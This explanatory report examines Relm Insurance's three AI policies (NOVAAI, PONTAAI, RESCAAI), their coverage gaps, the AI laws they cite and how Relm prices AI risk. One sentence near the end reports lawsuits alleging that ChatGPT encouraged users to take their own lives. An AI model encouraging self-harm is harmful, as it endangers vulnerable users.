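# Relm Insurance's AI policies: NOVAAI, PONTAAI and RESCAAI

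## What did Relm launch in January 2025, and why?

Relm Insurance, a Bermuda insurer that specialises in young industries, announced NOVAAI, PONTAAI and RESCAAI on 14 January 2025, three insurance policies for losses that artificial intelligence causes (Relm Insurance, 2025). NOVAAI is for companies that build and sell AI, and combines cyber insurance with cover for claims over AI products that fail. PONTAAI supplements a company's existing liability insurance and pays for AI claims that the existing insurance doesn't cover. RESCAAI pays a company's own losses when AI it bought from someone else goes wrong.

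*Relm Insurance launches AI suite of products* (2025), a report in Bermuda's daily newspaper, The Royal Gazette, appeared the same afternoon and relayed the company's account of the regulatory problem. The launch and its date therefore have a source outside Relm, but most public descriptions of what the policies cover come from Relm.

### The company behind the policies

Relm was five years old at the time. It says it received its general business licence from the Bermuda Monetary Authority, the island's financial regulator, in December 2019. It issued its first policy in March 2020, to an investment firm focused on blockchain. According to the Government of Bermuda's announcement, *New Insurer Relm Offers Cover for Cryptocurrency, Cannabis Businesses*, Relm was then owned by Deltec International Group, a financial services group in the Bahamas that also supplied its underwriting capacity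 (the money that backs its policies). Relm started with cryptocurrency and cannabis because, its chief executive Joseph Ziolkowski argued, companies in new sectors struggled to find affordable cover. The same announcement listed AI among the sectors Relm meant to insure later, along with digital banking, the gig economy and autonomous vehicles.

In December 2020 Relm obtained a second authorisation, as an "innovative insurer", under a framework that Relm says was designed for insurers of digital assets. A year later Demotech, which rates insurers' financial stability, gave it an A, or "Exceptional", rating. Relm could also build on NOVA, a cyber and technology policy that it had first sold to blockchain businesses and extended to other industries in October 2024. NOVAAI carries the same name.

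A Bermuda licence does not allow an insurer to sell everywhere. Ontario's financial regulator, FSRA, warned consumers in an undated notice, *Exercise caution before using Relm Insurance Limited in Bermuda*, that Relm had no licence to do insurance business in the province. To sell in the United States, Relm opened a managing general agent (MGA) there in December 2024. An MGA underwrites and issues policies on behalf of an insurer, which carries the risk. Insurance Journal covered the opening in *Relm Launches 50-State MGA to Be Led by Lavigne* (2024). Keith Lavigne, who had managed teams at AIG, Chubb and Everest, joined to run the underwriting.

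The agency holds licences in all 50 states and writes business on "AM Best A- rated paper", according to Relm Insurance's *Relm Becomes First Specialty Insurer for Innovative Industries with 50-State MGA*. AM Best is another rating agency, and "paper" is trade slang for the policy of the insurer named on the contract, which here is not Relm. An American buyer would deal with Relm's underwriters, but the other insurer would issue the policy and owe any claim. That insurer's financial strength therefore matters more to the buyer than Relm's own Demotech rating. Relm did not name the insurer in the announcement, so a buyer would have to find the name on the quotation or the policy.

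It is also unclear who ultimately bears the loss. NAIC's *Glossary of Insurance Terms*, published by the US state insurance regulators, defines fronting as an arrangement in which the insurer on the contract passes the entire risk to a reinsurer and keeps a commission. Often the fronting company is licensed in the relevant jurisdiction and the reinsurer is not. Relm had announced a fronting partnership with Trisura Specialty Insurance Company some years earlier. Relm did not say whether the 2024 agency works the same way, with some or all of the risk returning to Relm.

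Relm's January launch announcement did not tie the three AI policies to any particular insurer, so two customers in different countries could buy a policy with the same name and have contracts with different companies. Relm gave more detail about a similar British agency in October 2025, naming Bridgehaven Specialty UK as the supplier of capacity and listing AI among the industries covered (Relm Insurance, 2025).

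### The terms in Relm's descriptions

Relm wrote its product descriptions for brokers, who know the terms. The most important are first-party cover, which pays the policyholder's own losses, and third-party cover, also called liability cover, which pays claims that others bring and the cost of defending them. RESCAAI is a first-party policy and PONTAAI is a third-party one. Suppose a retailer's ordering system runs on a supplier's AI. If the system stops for two days, the lost income falls under first-party cover. If the system leaks a customer's data and she sues the retailer, her claim falls under third-party cover.

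Technology errors and omissions insurance, or Tech E&O, is liability cover for a technology company whose product or service fails and causes a customer loss. *Tech E&O*, a primer from the insurance reference publisher IRMI, gives the example of a parts maker whose components stop working six months after a computer manufacturer has built them into its machines. The machines are undamaged but useless, and the manufacturer wants its money back. General liability insurance, the standard policy for injury and property damage, may well not pay, since it often excludes losses from property that is "impaired" but not physically harmed. Tech E&O is meant to cover that financial loss, but it usually leaves physical damage to the general liability policy. An AI error resembles the parts maker's case when it produces only a bad answer and a customer loses money by relying on it.

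An exclusion is a clause that removes a kind of loss from a policy, and a carveback restores part of what an exclusion removed. For example, according to IRMI's primer, most Tech E&O policies exclude product recalls, but the better ones still pay damages for the loss of use of the failed product. Affirmative cover is cover that the policy expressly grants for a named risk. The insurance industry uses the term "silent AI" when a policy neither expressly grants nor excludes cover for AI. If such a policy is broadly worded, it may well cover an AI loss that nobody had in mind when drafting it, but the policyholder finds out only after making a claim.

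A policy's limit is the most the insurer will pay, and its retention is the first part of a loss, which the policyholder bears. An excess policy pays once the limit of the policy beneath it is used up. Difference in conditions (DIC) cover pays for losses that the narrower terms of the policy beneath it don't cover.

DIC is an old device that began in property insurance. IRMI's *difference-in-conditions insurance (DIC)* lists flood and earthquake as the usual gaps it fills. Multinational companies also use it to even out the policies they buy country by country. Pinsent Masons' *Flexsys v XL* summarises an English dispute whose contracts show how DIC works for liability. A master policy supplemented local policies in several countries. Its "difference in limits" clause paid the part of a loss that exceeded the local limit. A separate "difference in conditions" clause paid claims that the broader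 master policy covered but the local policy did not.

Suppose a firm has a liability policy with a $2 million limit that excludes AI, and a client sues over advice from the firm's AI system. The claim costs $1.5 million, and the liability insurer pays nothing because of the exclusion. An ordinary excess policy above the $2 million also pays nothing, because the claim is below that level and the underlying policy has paid out none of its limit. The excess policy would not pay a larger claim either if it repeated the AI exclusion, as excess policies commonly do.

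Suppose the firm also has a DIC policy that covers AI liability, with a $100,000 retention and a limit well above the claim. Because the underlying policy does not cover the loss, the DIC insurer pays everything above the retention, which is $1.4 million of the $1.5 million claim. The firm pays $100,000 instead of the whole claim.

The sum is easy to work out because the exclusion is clear. If the $2 million policy did not mention AI, the DIC insurer might argue that the liability insurer should pay first, and the liability insurer might argue that it had never agreed to insure AI. The wording of the DIC policy would decide how long the firm has to wait and what it must prove. In *Relm's PONTAAI Solution*, Relm Insurance promises cover when the underlying policies "fall short", but that phrase does not settle either point.

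### The four problems Relm named

Relm presented the policies as an answer to four difficulties, one of which was regulation. It pointed to the European Union's AI Act, US state laws and guidelines elsewhere, which differ in what they require and how strictly authorities enforce them. Claire Davey, Relm's head of product innovation and emerging risk, later argued in an interview the company published as *US AI Action Plan vs. EU AI Act* that a startup lacks the staff to follow several sets of rules, and that investors may hold back if they fear a regulator will harm the business.

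Relm also named security as a concern. AI systems can expose a company to data breaches and to adversarial attacks, in which someone crafts inputs to make a system misbehave. The damage may fall on the company, its customers or both, so an insurer has to consider first-party and third-party cover together.

It can also be unclear who is liable for a biased decision. If a hiring tool discriminates against applicants, the fault might lie with the developer of the model, the vendor that packaged it or the employer that relied on it. Relm said this uncertainty makes both underwriting and claims handling difficult. An insurance policy cannot resolve it, but can pay for the policyholder's defence while a court decides who is at fault.

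Silent AI, the fourth problem, is the most closely connected to what Relm was selling. Ziolkowski said the aim was to provide "clarity and confidence" where traditional approaches fell short. This sales argument is coherent, because if nobody knows what existing policies cover, a policy that expressly names AI is valuable even to a buyer whose old policy might have paid.

Davey said at the launch that AI risks "are not homogenous" because what can go wrong depends on how an organisation uses the technology, so Relm offered three products instead of one. A developer fears claims from customers who relied on its software, while a company that only uses another firm's AI to run its warehouse may worry more about losing access to it for a week. Davey said in Journal of Cyber Policy's *AI and Insurance* that Relm insures both the makers and the adopters of AI because losses can arise anywhere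 between them.

A single company can fit Relm's description of the intended user for all three policies. For example, a software company that builds a recruitment tool on another firm's language model sells an AI product, may have older liability policies that exclude AI, and depends on a supplier's system. Its choice depends on which losses it most needs to insure and what cover it already has.

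### The precedent of silent cyber

Davey compares silent AI with "silent cyber" around 2017, when many ordinary policies didn't mention computer attacks. For example, a property insurer that covered a factory against fire might discover that it had also covered a fire started by a hacker, without having charged for that risk.

The Prudential Regulation Authority (2017), the part of the Bank of England that supervises insurers, reviewed their exposure to cyber risk between October 2015 and June 2016 and published its expectations in July 2017. It distinguished affirmative cyber risk, from policies that explicitly cover cyber losses, from non-affirmative or silent cyber risk, from policies that neither explicitly include nor exclude them. It expected insurers to reduce their unintended exposure, which they could do by charging more and offering explicit cover, writing robust exclusions, or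 capping the amount they would pay.

Progress was slow. The regulator surveyed insurers again in May 2018, and its director of insurance supervision reported the results in a letter to chief executives, *Cyber underwriting risk* (Sweeney, 2019). For property, marine, aviation and transport business, firms' estimates of their silent exposure ranged from zero to the full limits of their policies. Differences between their portfolios explained some of this range, but Sweeney attributed much of it to how firms perceived the risk. Some thought a cyber event could cost them as much as a major natural catastrophe in the United States. She told insurers to draw up action plans, with dates, by the middle of 2019.

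Lloyd's of London, the insurance market, went further by requiring every first-party property damage policy starting on or after 1 January 2020 to either grant or exclude cyber cover (Dunn, 2019, *Providing clarity for Lloyd's customers on coverage for cyber exposures*). Liability insurance and treaty reinsurance (cover that insurers buy for a whole book of policies) were to follow in two phases during 2020 and 2021. In September 2022, the European Union's insurance authority, EIOPA, urged national supervisors to watch insurers that had no plan for their silent exposure (*Supervisory statement on the management of non-affirmative cyber exposures*, 2022).

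Davey expects the same to happen with AI. In Relm Insurance's *Edge of Hot Topics*, another interview, she said that most insurers were staying silent and "hedging their bets" on whether to pay. Policyholders might not be able to rely on the courts, since some jurisdictions read an ambiguous policy in the customer's favour and others in the insurer's. Davey speaks as a competitor of these insurers, but others share her view. Regulation Tomorrow's *Silent AI risks finally make some noise* (2026), a law-firm commentary, makes the same comparison and cites a survey by the broker Gallagher in which one in five insurance professionals reported that their clients had already suffered losses linked to AI.

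The parallel has limits. AI liability includes biased decisions, copyright infringement and bad professional advice, none of which requires a security failure, so a cyber policy that is clear about hacking may not address them. Many businesses also depend on the same few model developers, so one faulty model could produce losses under many policies at once, which insurers call aggregation risk. The Australian regulators' letters of spring 2026 that Regulation Tomorrow discusses concern governance and cyber resilience, and are not an AI version of the Lloyd's rule.

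The Lloyd's rule required clarity, so insurers could comply by either covering cyber losses or excluding them. If insurers now add AI exclusions to policies that don't mention AI, customers will know where they stand but may have less cover than before. Relm designed PONTAAI for buyers in that position, and they may become more common. According to a Financial Times report cited by S&P Global, AIG, W. R. Berkley and Great American have since asked US regulators for permission to limit their liability for AI claims.

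## What does each policy cover, and for whom?

The table shows the intended buyers and main covers that Relm Insurance gave at the launch.

| | NOVAAI | PONTAAI | RESCAAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type | Cyber and Tech E&O | Excess DIC liability | First-party |
| Intended buyer | AI platforms and sellers of AI products | Users or developers of AI whose liability policies may exclude it | Firms that run on, or embed, another company's AI |
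| Main covers | Product failure, AI-generated content, regulatory liability, discrimination, deepfake crime | Eight kinds of liability claim | Business interruption, reputational harm, recall expenses, incident response |
| Bodily injury and property damage | Not listed | Listed | Not listed |

Relm calls these lists "coverage highlights", so a policy may cover more than its list mentions, and its exclusions may remove some of the listed cover.

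### NOVAAI

The core of NOVAAI is its Tech E&O half. According to Relm Insurance's *Relm’s NOVAAI Solution*, this half pays claims and expenses that arise from errors or failures in AI services, or in AI products that the policyholder sells, licenses or distributes.

The section on AI-generated content covers copyright infringement and defamation. Relm's example is a game studio that uses a generative model to create customisable avatars, some of which closely resemble characters from existing franchises. The rightsholders argue that the avatars are unauthorised adaptations, that the studio profits from selling them, and that training the model on protected designs may also have been unlawful. Relm says that NOVAAI could insure the resulting damages and defence costs. The studio sells a game, not AI software, so Relm seems to read "AI-based product" broadly. However, Relm describes this cover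 as applying to disputes over content that AI tools create, which are different from disputes over training data. A developer that trains its own models should check that the policy wording includes both.

Discrimination is covered through a carveback. Relm gives the example of a company that sells recruitment software that analyses résumés, filters candidates and conducts automated interviews. Regulators discover that the software disadvantages certain demographic groups, and they investigate under AI regulations and anti-discrimination law. Relm lists the consequences for the company as the cost of defending and settling claims, civil fines, and business lost through damage to its reputation.

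NOVAAI lists cover for the claims and, with a qualification, the fines, but not for business lost after bad publicity. Relm lists reputational cover only in RESCAAI, which is for failures of a supplier's AI and so would not obviously help a company whose own product caused the scandal. Relm also has not published the carveback's wording, which might treat applicants screened for a customer differently from applicants for the policyholder's own jobs.

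NOVAAI pays fines only "where insurable by law". Many legal systems forbid insurers to pay at least some penalties, because a fine does little to punish or deter the offender if an insurer pays it. The rules vary by country and type of penalty. Suppose the recruitment company spends $500,000 on legal fees during an investigation, and the regulator then fines it $2 million. Leaving aside the retention and the limit, NOVAAI would pay $2.5 million if the law allows insurers to cover that fine, and $500,000 if it does not.

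It may also be unclear which country's law decides whether a fine can be insured, since the company, the regulator and the insurer can be in three different places. Some liability policies apply whichever relevant law is most favourable to the policyholder, but Relm has not said whether NOVAAI does. In an interview published by Relm Insurance, Davey recommended insurance as a "financial backstop" for companies that cannot tell how severe penalties under the EU's AI Act will be, but insurance can pay the fines themselves only where the law allows it.

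The deepfake cover differs from the others because it concerns money stolen from the policyholder. Relm Insurance's *Redefining Risk* gives the example of a February 2024 fraud in Hong Kong that cost a multinational company $25 million. The criminals used deepfakes of senior managers in a video conference to instruct an employee to transfer the money. Commercial crime policies often cover "social engineering", meaning tricks that persuade staff to hand over money or information, but Relm argues that they rarely account for the full range of AI risks. A buyer that already has a crime policy should compare the two, since an ordinary social engineering clause might cover fraudulent video calls as well as emails. Insurers also often set a lower limit for this type of fraud than for the rest of the policy, and Relm has not published such a limit.

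Relm gives little detail about the cyber half of NOVAAI. The policy's highlights do not mention ransom payments, the restoration of lost data or the cost of notifying people after a breach, all of which are common in cyber insurance. Relm Insurance's *Artificial Intelligence Insurance*, a general sales page, names two threats particular to AI companies, which are data poisoning, in which someone corrupts the data used to train a model, and theft of the model itself. Relm offers "customized insurance solutions" for both but does not link either to NOVAAI. A company whose main asset is its model would need to know whether the policy pays for the value of a stolen model or only for claims that customers bring afterwards.

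Physical harm is another likely gap. Relm gives the hypothetical example of a company whose diagnostic tool for heart disease, trained mainly on data from men, misdiagnoses women. Relm says NOVAAI would cover fines where insurable, the cost of responding to the investigation, and damages if healthcare institutions sue the company for negligence or breach of contract, but it does not mention claims by the women themselves. In its article on PONTAAI, Relm also says that Tech E&O insurance excludes bodily injury arising from a vendor's products, and NOVAAI is partly a Tech E&O policy. Relm adds in its guide to Tech E&O for AI products that some enterprise customers require product liability insurance if the AI controls physical systems. NOVAAI may therefore not be enough for a company that sells medical or robotic AI.

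### PONTAAI

Many of PONTAAI's intended buyers would not think of themselves as AI companies. In Invezz's *Relm executive says insurers lack capacity for Bybit-scale crypto hacks* (2026), Christian Davies, Relm's global head of distribution and innovation, gave the example of a law firm. If the firm uses an AI tool wrongly or relies on it too much, the firm is the one exposed. Even if the developer made a mistake, Davies said, the firm would have to prove how much the tool had been customised before it could pursue the developer.

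Relm lists eight heads of liability:

- professional negligence
- intellectual property infringement
- personal injury
- discrimination
- privacy breach
- bodily injury
- property damage
- violation of AI regulations

In insurance, personal injury usually means harms such as defamation or wrongful detention, while bodily injury means physical harm or illness. A chatbot that falsely calls someone a thief may cause personal injury, and a delivery robot that knocks someone over may cause bodily injury.

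Relm's main example is a private healthcare provider that uses a predictive AI tool to help evaluate patients. The tool misdiagnoses a critical condition, which delays treatment, and the patient suffers severe complications. The patient sues the provider for negligence and leaves the vendor of the tool alone. Relm Insurance goes through four types of insurance that might respond:

- Medical malpractice insurance may exclude claims related to computer failures, or may not mention them.
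- The provider's general liability policy typically excludes bodily injury arising from professional healthcare.
- Product liability insurance typically covers the vendor, but not a provider that uses the vendor's product.
- Tech E&O insurance, which vendors typically buy, excludes bodily injury.

The gap exists in some cases, but it is narrower than the example of four failed policies suggests. Product liability and Tech E&O are the vendor's insurance and would not normally defend the provider. General liability insurers leave medical negligence to malpractice insurers, whether or not a computer was involved. The provider's cover therefore depends almost entirely on the malpractice policy. If that policy excludes computer failures, the provider has no other cover and PONTAAI could be very valuable. If it doesn't mention them, the provider can argue that the patient is suing over negligent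 care, which is what malpractice insurance is for. Relm does not cite a malpractice policy that excludes computer failures.

The evidence of AI exclusions is better for general liability insurance. The Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policy forms for insurers, introduced an exclusion for generative AI in January 2026, according to the law firm Fenwick. Generative AI produces text, images and other content, so the exclusion may not apply to a predictive diagnostic tool. The exclusion supports Relm's argument more strongly for a shop whose chatbot gives a customer dangerous advice.

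In Relm's other example, a logistics firm uses AI to manage inventory and plan routes, and the system sometimes makes bad recommendations. Shipments arrive late, the firm misses contractual deadlines and its clients impose financial penalties. The firm's cyber policy pays only for income lost through catastrophic security failures, and its Tech E&O policy excludes performance problems linked to other companies' AI tools. Relm presents PONTAAI as the solution but does not say that the policy would pay the penalties, which makes this example harder to assess.

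PONTAAI may not cover the penalties a logistics firm owes under contract for late deliveries. Relm describes the cover as being for damages, claim expenses and civil fines that result from negligent acts, errors or omissions "in AI services". A penalty that two companies agreed in a contract is not a civil fine, and an insurer might dispute that it counts as damages. Liability policies commonly exclude obligations that exist only because the policyholder accepted them in a contract. Suppose a late delivery spoils goods worth $30,000 and the contract sets a penalty of $50,000. An insurer that accepts liability for the spoiled goods might still refuse the other $20,000. The firm also sells deliveries, not AI services, so its errors may not be covered at all. Relm says that NOVAAI would cover breach of contract claims in its heart disease example, but does not say this about PONTAAI. A logistics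 firm would need a written answer from Relm before relying on the policy.

PONTAAI is a liability policy, so it would not normally replace the firm's own lost income, even though Relm mentions the cyber policy's narrow income cover as part of the gap. RESCAAI might replace that income if another company supplied the AI.

### RESCAAI

RESCAAI has four covers, according to *Relm’s RESCAAI Solution*. Business interruption cover protects the policyholder's income if a failure or breach of a third-party AI system disrupts its operations. Reputational harm cover pays for lost income and extra expenses after negative media exposure tied to AI. Recall cover reimburses the expense of taking products off the market because of an AI failure or breach. Incident response cover pays to investigate the scope and source of the failure so that the policyholder can fix it.

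As Relm describes it, RESCAAI could cover AI failures as well as breaches. This matters because the cyber policy in Relm's logistics example would not respond to an AI system that simply malfunctioned. Relm's first example of RESCAAI involves a breach. On Black Friday, an attack disables the AI that an online shop uses for product recommendations and inventory, and customers abandon their purchases. Relm says the policy would reimburse lost income and pay for incident response, including a forensic investigation.

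The second example shows the policy's limits better. A manufacturer sells interactive toys that use another company's AI to understand and answer children's voices. After a software update introduces a bug, the toys behave unpredictably and may put children at risk, so the manufacturer has to recall them. Relm Insurance lists many costs the manufacturer faces "without specialized coverage", but does not say that RESCAAI pays all of them.

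For the recall itself, Relm lists the costs of retrieving and disposing of the toys, compensating customers, manufacturing replacements, logistics and customer service. But it describes the cover only as "expenses for recalling products from the market". Retrieval clearly fits that phrase, and disposal, logistics and customer service plausibly do. Compensation and replacements are less certain, because an insurer can treat them as costs of selling a defective product rather than of recalling it. They could also be among the largest costs. If the manufacturer recalls 100,000 toys, shipping and disposal at $5 each would cost $500,000, and making replacements at $20 each would cost another $2 million.

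Relm also lists lost market share, weaker customer loyalty and closer attention from regulators. The reputational cover could pay for income lost after bad publicity, but Relm does not describe paying for lost market share itself or for answering a regulator's questions. Finally, the manufacturer suspends production and distribution while it fixes the problem. The business interruption cover applies when an AI failure disrupts operations. Here the faulty AI is inside the toys and the factory still works, so whether a decision to stop production counts as a disruption depends on the policy wording.

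If a toy injures a child, RESCAAI does not cover the family's claim against the manufacturer, because that is a third-party claim. The manufacturer would need product liability insurance, or PONTAAI if its product liability policy excludes AI.

### The AI laws that Relm cites

Relm described its cover for regulatory violations in early 2025, and both laws it names have changed since. One of them, the EU's AI Act, sets strict requirements for "high-risk" systems, including those that employers use for hiring. These requirements were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them in July 2026. According to the law firm Cooley, this was mainly because the technical standards that companies need to show compliance were not ready. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as recruitment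 software, and 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices and toys.

As of December 2026, the high-risk duties do not yet apply to the recruitment company or the maker of the heart disease tool in Relm's examples. If NOVAAI runs for a year at a time, as liability policies for technology companies usually do, a policy bought now would expire at about the time the duties for recruitment software begin. But the Act's bans on certain uses of AI have applied since February 2025, its duties for general-purpose models since August 2025, and its transparency rules for chatbots and deepfakes since August 2026. The regulatory cover is therefore more immediately useful to a company that provides a general-purpose model or a chatbot than to most of the companies in Relm's examples.

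Relm's description of PONTAAI cites Colorado's AI Act, which never took effect. On 14 May 2026 the state repealed it and replaced it with a law on automated decisions about matters such as jobs, housing, lending and healthcare (Colorado General Assembly, *Automated Decision-Making Technology*, 2026). The new duties start on 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned in May that a legal challenge by the AI company xAI could delay them, but on 20 November Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* (2026) still gave the January date.

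The milder replacement drops the general duty of reasonable care and the annual impact assessments, but requires companies to inform consumers, document their systems and keep records. Only the state's attorney general can enforce it, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. Until 2030, the attorney general must give a company 60 days to correct a violation if correction seems possible.

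The state was still drafting the detailed rules in October. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, asked on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce for at least twelve months to comply. The attorney general's office had offered only to concentrate at first on "egregious and intentional violations". PONTAAI would cover few fines during that period, because Relm describes the policy's cover for fines as applying to negligent acts, errors and omissions, and an intentional violation is none of these.

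Discrimination lawsuits may matter more to a buyer in Colorado than fines. The state's new law gives individuals no new right to sue, but it sets rules for dividing fault between developers and users of AI when someone sues under existing discrimination law. A developer and a user could then each owe part of the same claim, and each would need its own insurance.

### Terms that Relm has not published

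Relm has not published the wording, limits, retentions, prices or exclusions of any of the three policies. It states on its website that its descriptions are not a binding commitment, that the policy wording governs any cover, and that cover may not be available everywhere. If the wording excludes a claim that resembles one of Relm's examples, the example will probably not help the policyholder much.

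The most important missing figure for RESCAAI may be its waiting period. Business interruption policies often start to pay only after an outage has lasted a set number of hours. If the online shop's AI fails for six hours on Black Friday and the waiting period is eight hours, the shop receives nothing for its lost sales. Relm also hasn't said how long the policy replaces income after an outage, or whether an AI system that keeps running but gives worse answers has "failed".

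A buyer of any of the three policies would need to check how Relm defines artificial intelligence. A narrow definition could leave out an older statistical tool that the buyer's other insurer counts as AI and excludes. Neither insurer would then cover the tool, which is the problem PONTAAI is supposed to solve.

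## How does Relm select and price AI risks?

Insurers usually price a policy from past losses. If 1,000 similar companies buy the same policy, and ten of them make claims averaging $200,000 in a typical year, claims cost the insurer $2,000 per policy. To set the price, it adds its expenses, a profit and a margin for error. The insurer therefore needs to know how often losses happen and how much each one costs, but there are too few recorded losses from AI to estimate either with confidence.

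### What the loss data show

Recorded losses so far fall in a few areas. Sellers (2026), in *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history*, reported on a study of 713 incidents and 249 lawsuits, which found that harm had appeared first in deepfakes and copyright disputes and rarely involved companies that deploy AI. Copyright suits mainly affect developers at present. Artists, entertainment firms and media companies had filed well over 100 intellectual property suits against AI developers by the middle of 2026, according to LiveNews.co.nz's *Allianz* (2026), a press release from the insurer Allianz Commercial. Relm therefore has some evidence about NOVAAI's customers, but very little about the law firms, hospitals and shops that might buy PONTAAI or RESCAAI.

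Deployers are still risky to insure. Risk & Insurance's *Traditional Insurance Leaves Enterprises Exposed as AI Liability Claims Surge* points out that they can be legally responsible for a model's output without being able to see how its developer trained it. The lawsuit counts also don't show how many companies use AI. A total of 249 lawsuits would be alarming if 10,000 companies used AI but trivial if ten million did.

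Incidents are also a poor guide to lawsuits. *Visible to the Court* (2026) compares a database of AI incidents with the opinions of US federal courts. Failures and limitations of AI systems made up 26% of the incidents but had no clear counterpart in the court opinions. Discrimination and unequal performance made up about 15% of the incidents, while similar topics made up less than 5% of the opinions. An insurer that priced liability cover from incidents alone could charge too much for some risks and too little for others.

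Insurers' claims records make AI losses hard to measure. Allianz says that AI would not rank among the top 20 causes of loss for commercial insurers, but that many AI losses are recorded as cyber, product liability or crime claims. *AI Losses Are Hiding Inside Other Insurance Claims, Allianz Says* (Hinton, 2026) reports that most insurers are not yet set up to track them. One of the clearest trends is a rise in lawsuits by shareholders who accuse companies of misleading them about AI. Investors filed 22 AI-related securities class actions in the United States between January and August 2026, compared with 16 in all of 2025. Such claims normally fall under directors' and officers' insurance, which Relm does not list in its three AI policies.

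Even good records would go out of date quickly. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, argue that actuarial models will always lag behind AI, because the length of the tasks that AI agents can complete alone doubles roughly every four months. The lead author works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells AI insurance based on technical testing and so benefits from this argument. But the difficulty is real, because a claim from 2024 may involve a kind of system that nobody uses any more.

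### Relm's stated method

Relm's account of its method comes from interviews with its executives. Davey told Crowdfund Insider's *Insurance in the AI Era* that Relm starts before any customer applies, by learning how a technology works and how it differs from familiar ones. This can involve university seminars and meetings with investors. Relm also studies the relevant regulation and what other insurers and their supervisors are doing.

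A week after the launch, Ziolkowski told Snape (2025), in *Relm CEO on insuring the ‘next economic frontiers’*, that Relm had consulted outside lawyers about changing regulation and silent AI for its AI policies. Ziolkowski added that Relm looks for gaps it can fill by watching which risks the major insurers exclude. This is a good way to find customers, but it gives Relm little help in setting prices, since a large insurer may have excluded a risk because it expected to lose money on it.

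Relm then looks for substitute data. In Business Reporter's *Shifting the Paradigm*, an interview that Relm sponsored, Davey said the company uses comparable risks to estimate losses, aggregation and regulatory fines. It supplements these estimates with pilot projects, technical analysis and information from data providers. She did not name the providers or describe any pilot's results. The only AI comparison she has explained is with penalties under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law.

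The last step is to examine the applicant. In Intelligent Insurer's *Silent cyber whispers cautionary historic tale to AI risk*, an interview from early 2026, Davey named the things Relm looks at:

- whether people oversee the AI system, and how closely
- where the training data came from, under what licences, and how the company used it
- whether the company tests the system regularly, and not only before release
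- audits and risk assessments
- readiness for regulation

These checks match the covers fairly well. A developer that can produce licences for its training data is less likely to lose a copyright case. A recruiter that reviews rejected candidates may notice a biased tool before a regulator does. Repeated testing matters because AI products change after release. In Relm's example of the interactive toys, a software update introduced the fault, so a test before launch would have missed it.

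Davey also told Crowdfund Insider that Relm looks for controls against bias and leaks of confidential data, and that it has to assess risks in more depth in the United States, where the rules are less clear than in the EU. The same product could therefore face more scrutiny if it is sold in the United States rather than the EU.

Governance checks are more useful for choosing customers than for setting prices. They can show that one applicant is safer than another, but not whether the safer one should pay $20,000 or $60,000. Relm hasn't published how much weight each check carries or how much a good result lowers the premium. Davey has said only that its approach is generally "to stay cautious" because similar data cannot provide all the answers. In an interview with Journal of Cyber Policy, she recommended that insurers keep adjusting their cover, prices and reserves (money set aside for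 future claims). An insurer can adjust its prices when a policy is renewed, but it cannot charge more for a past year that turned out badly.

It is also unclear how Relm treats young companies. Davey acknowledged that founders have many other demands on their time and said Relm wants to help startups as their governance matures. Startups are among the customers Relm most wants, and it would turn many of them away if it reviewed them strictly.

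### The comparison with GDPR fines

Davey uses GDPR cases on the grounds that the AI Act has a very similar structure of regulation, fines and penalties. This is broadly right, since Article 83 of the GDPR and Article 99 of the AI Act both cap fines at either a fixed sum or a share of the company's worldwide annual turnover.

| | GDPR | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Most serious breaches | €20 million or 4%, for example for violating people's data rights | €35 million or 7%, for prohibited uses of AI |
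| Other main duties | €10 million or 2%, for example for poor security | €15 million or 3%, including the duties for high-risk systems |
| Misleading the authorities | No separate level | €7.5 million or 1% |
| Which maximum applies to a large company | The higher | The higher |
| Which maximum applies to a small or medium-sized company | The higher | The lower |

The last row matters most for an insurer of startups. For example, a company with 60 employees and a turnover of €20 million could breach its duties when selling recruitment software, a high-risk use. Because the company is small, the lower figure applies, so the most it could pay is 3% of its turnover, or €600,000. For a company with a turnover of €2 billion, the higher figure applies, so the maximum is 3% of turnover, or €60 million.

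Under the GDPR's upper level of fines, the small company's maximum would be €20 million, more than 33 times as much as under the AI Act. The large company's would be €80 million, only a third more. An insurer that applied the GDPR maximums to AI would greatly overestimate what a startup might owe. Relm says it uses data from actual cases, which should reduce the error, since regulators have to keep GDPR fines proportionate and rarely approach the maximum for a small firm. But Relm would still need to adjust for each customer's size, and it has not said whether it does.

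GDPR cases can also indicate how long investigations last and what lawyers charge. They are less useful for estimating how often regulators will impose fines, because the duties for AI systems differ from those under GDPR. According to the law firm Anderson Kill, a provider of a high-risk system must run a quality management system and monitor the product after sale, while a deployer must arrange human oversight and keep logs. These duties do not begin until December 2027, so nobody can check the comparison against experience yet.

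Many of the largest AI claims are unrelated to fines. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright suit over its training data, according to Econofact. No privacy case would have helped an insurer predict that sum. The settlement also left the legal question open, so it is a weak guide to the next case. Davey sees the same problem in copyright litigation generally, because companies settle before judgment and insurers learn little about who would have won.

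Bodily injury is even less like data protection. S&P Global reported that OpenAI faces several lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT encouraged users to take their own lives. Davey expects the most disruptive future losses to include injury and wrongful death claims, autonomous systems and harm to children. PONTAAI lists bodily injury as a cover, so Relm must already be charging for this risk, even though data protection, the only comparison it has named, is no guide to the price.

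### Generative AI and losses that arrive together

Relm is more worried about generative AI than about other kinds. Davey told Intelligent Insurer that customers struggle to find cover for generative models and that Relm fears the models' "quite catastrophic, large exposure". Relm is most concerned about models that were trained on large amounts of licensed material or that produce user-generated content. Thousands of rightsholders can bring claims over one such model at once.

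Insurers also face aggregation risk, the chance that one event causes claims from many customers. According to Trout and colleagues, three providers supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments. Suppose an insurer has sold 200 policies, each with a $1 million limit and a 1% chance of a full loss in a year. If the losses are independent, the insurer expects to pay about $2 million and will rarely pay more than $6 million. But if 60 of those customers use the same model and a faulty update causes each of them a full loss, the insurer owes $60 million.

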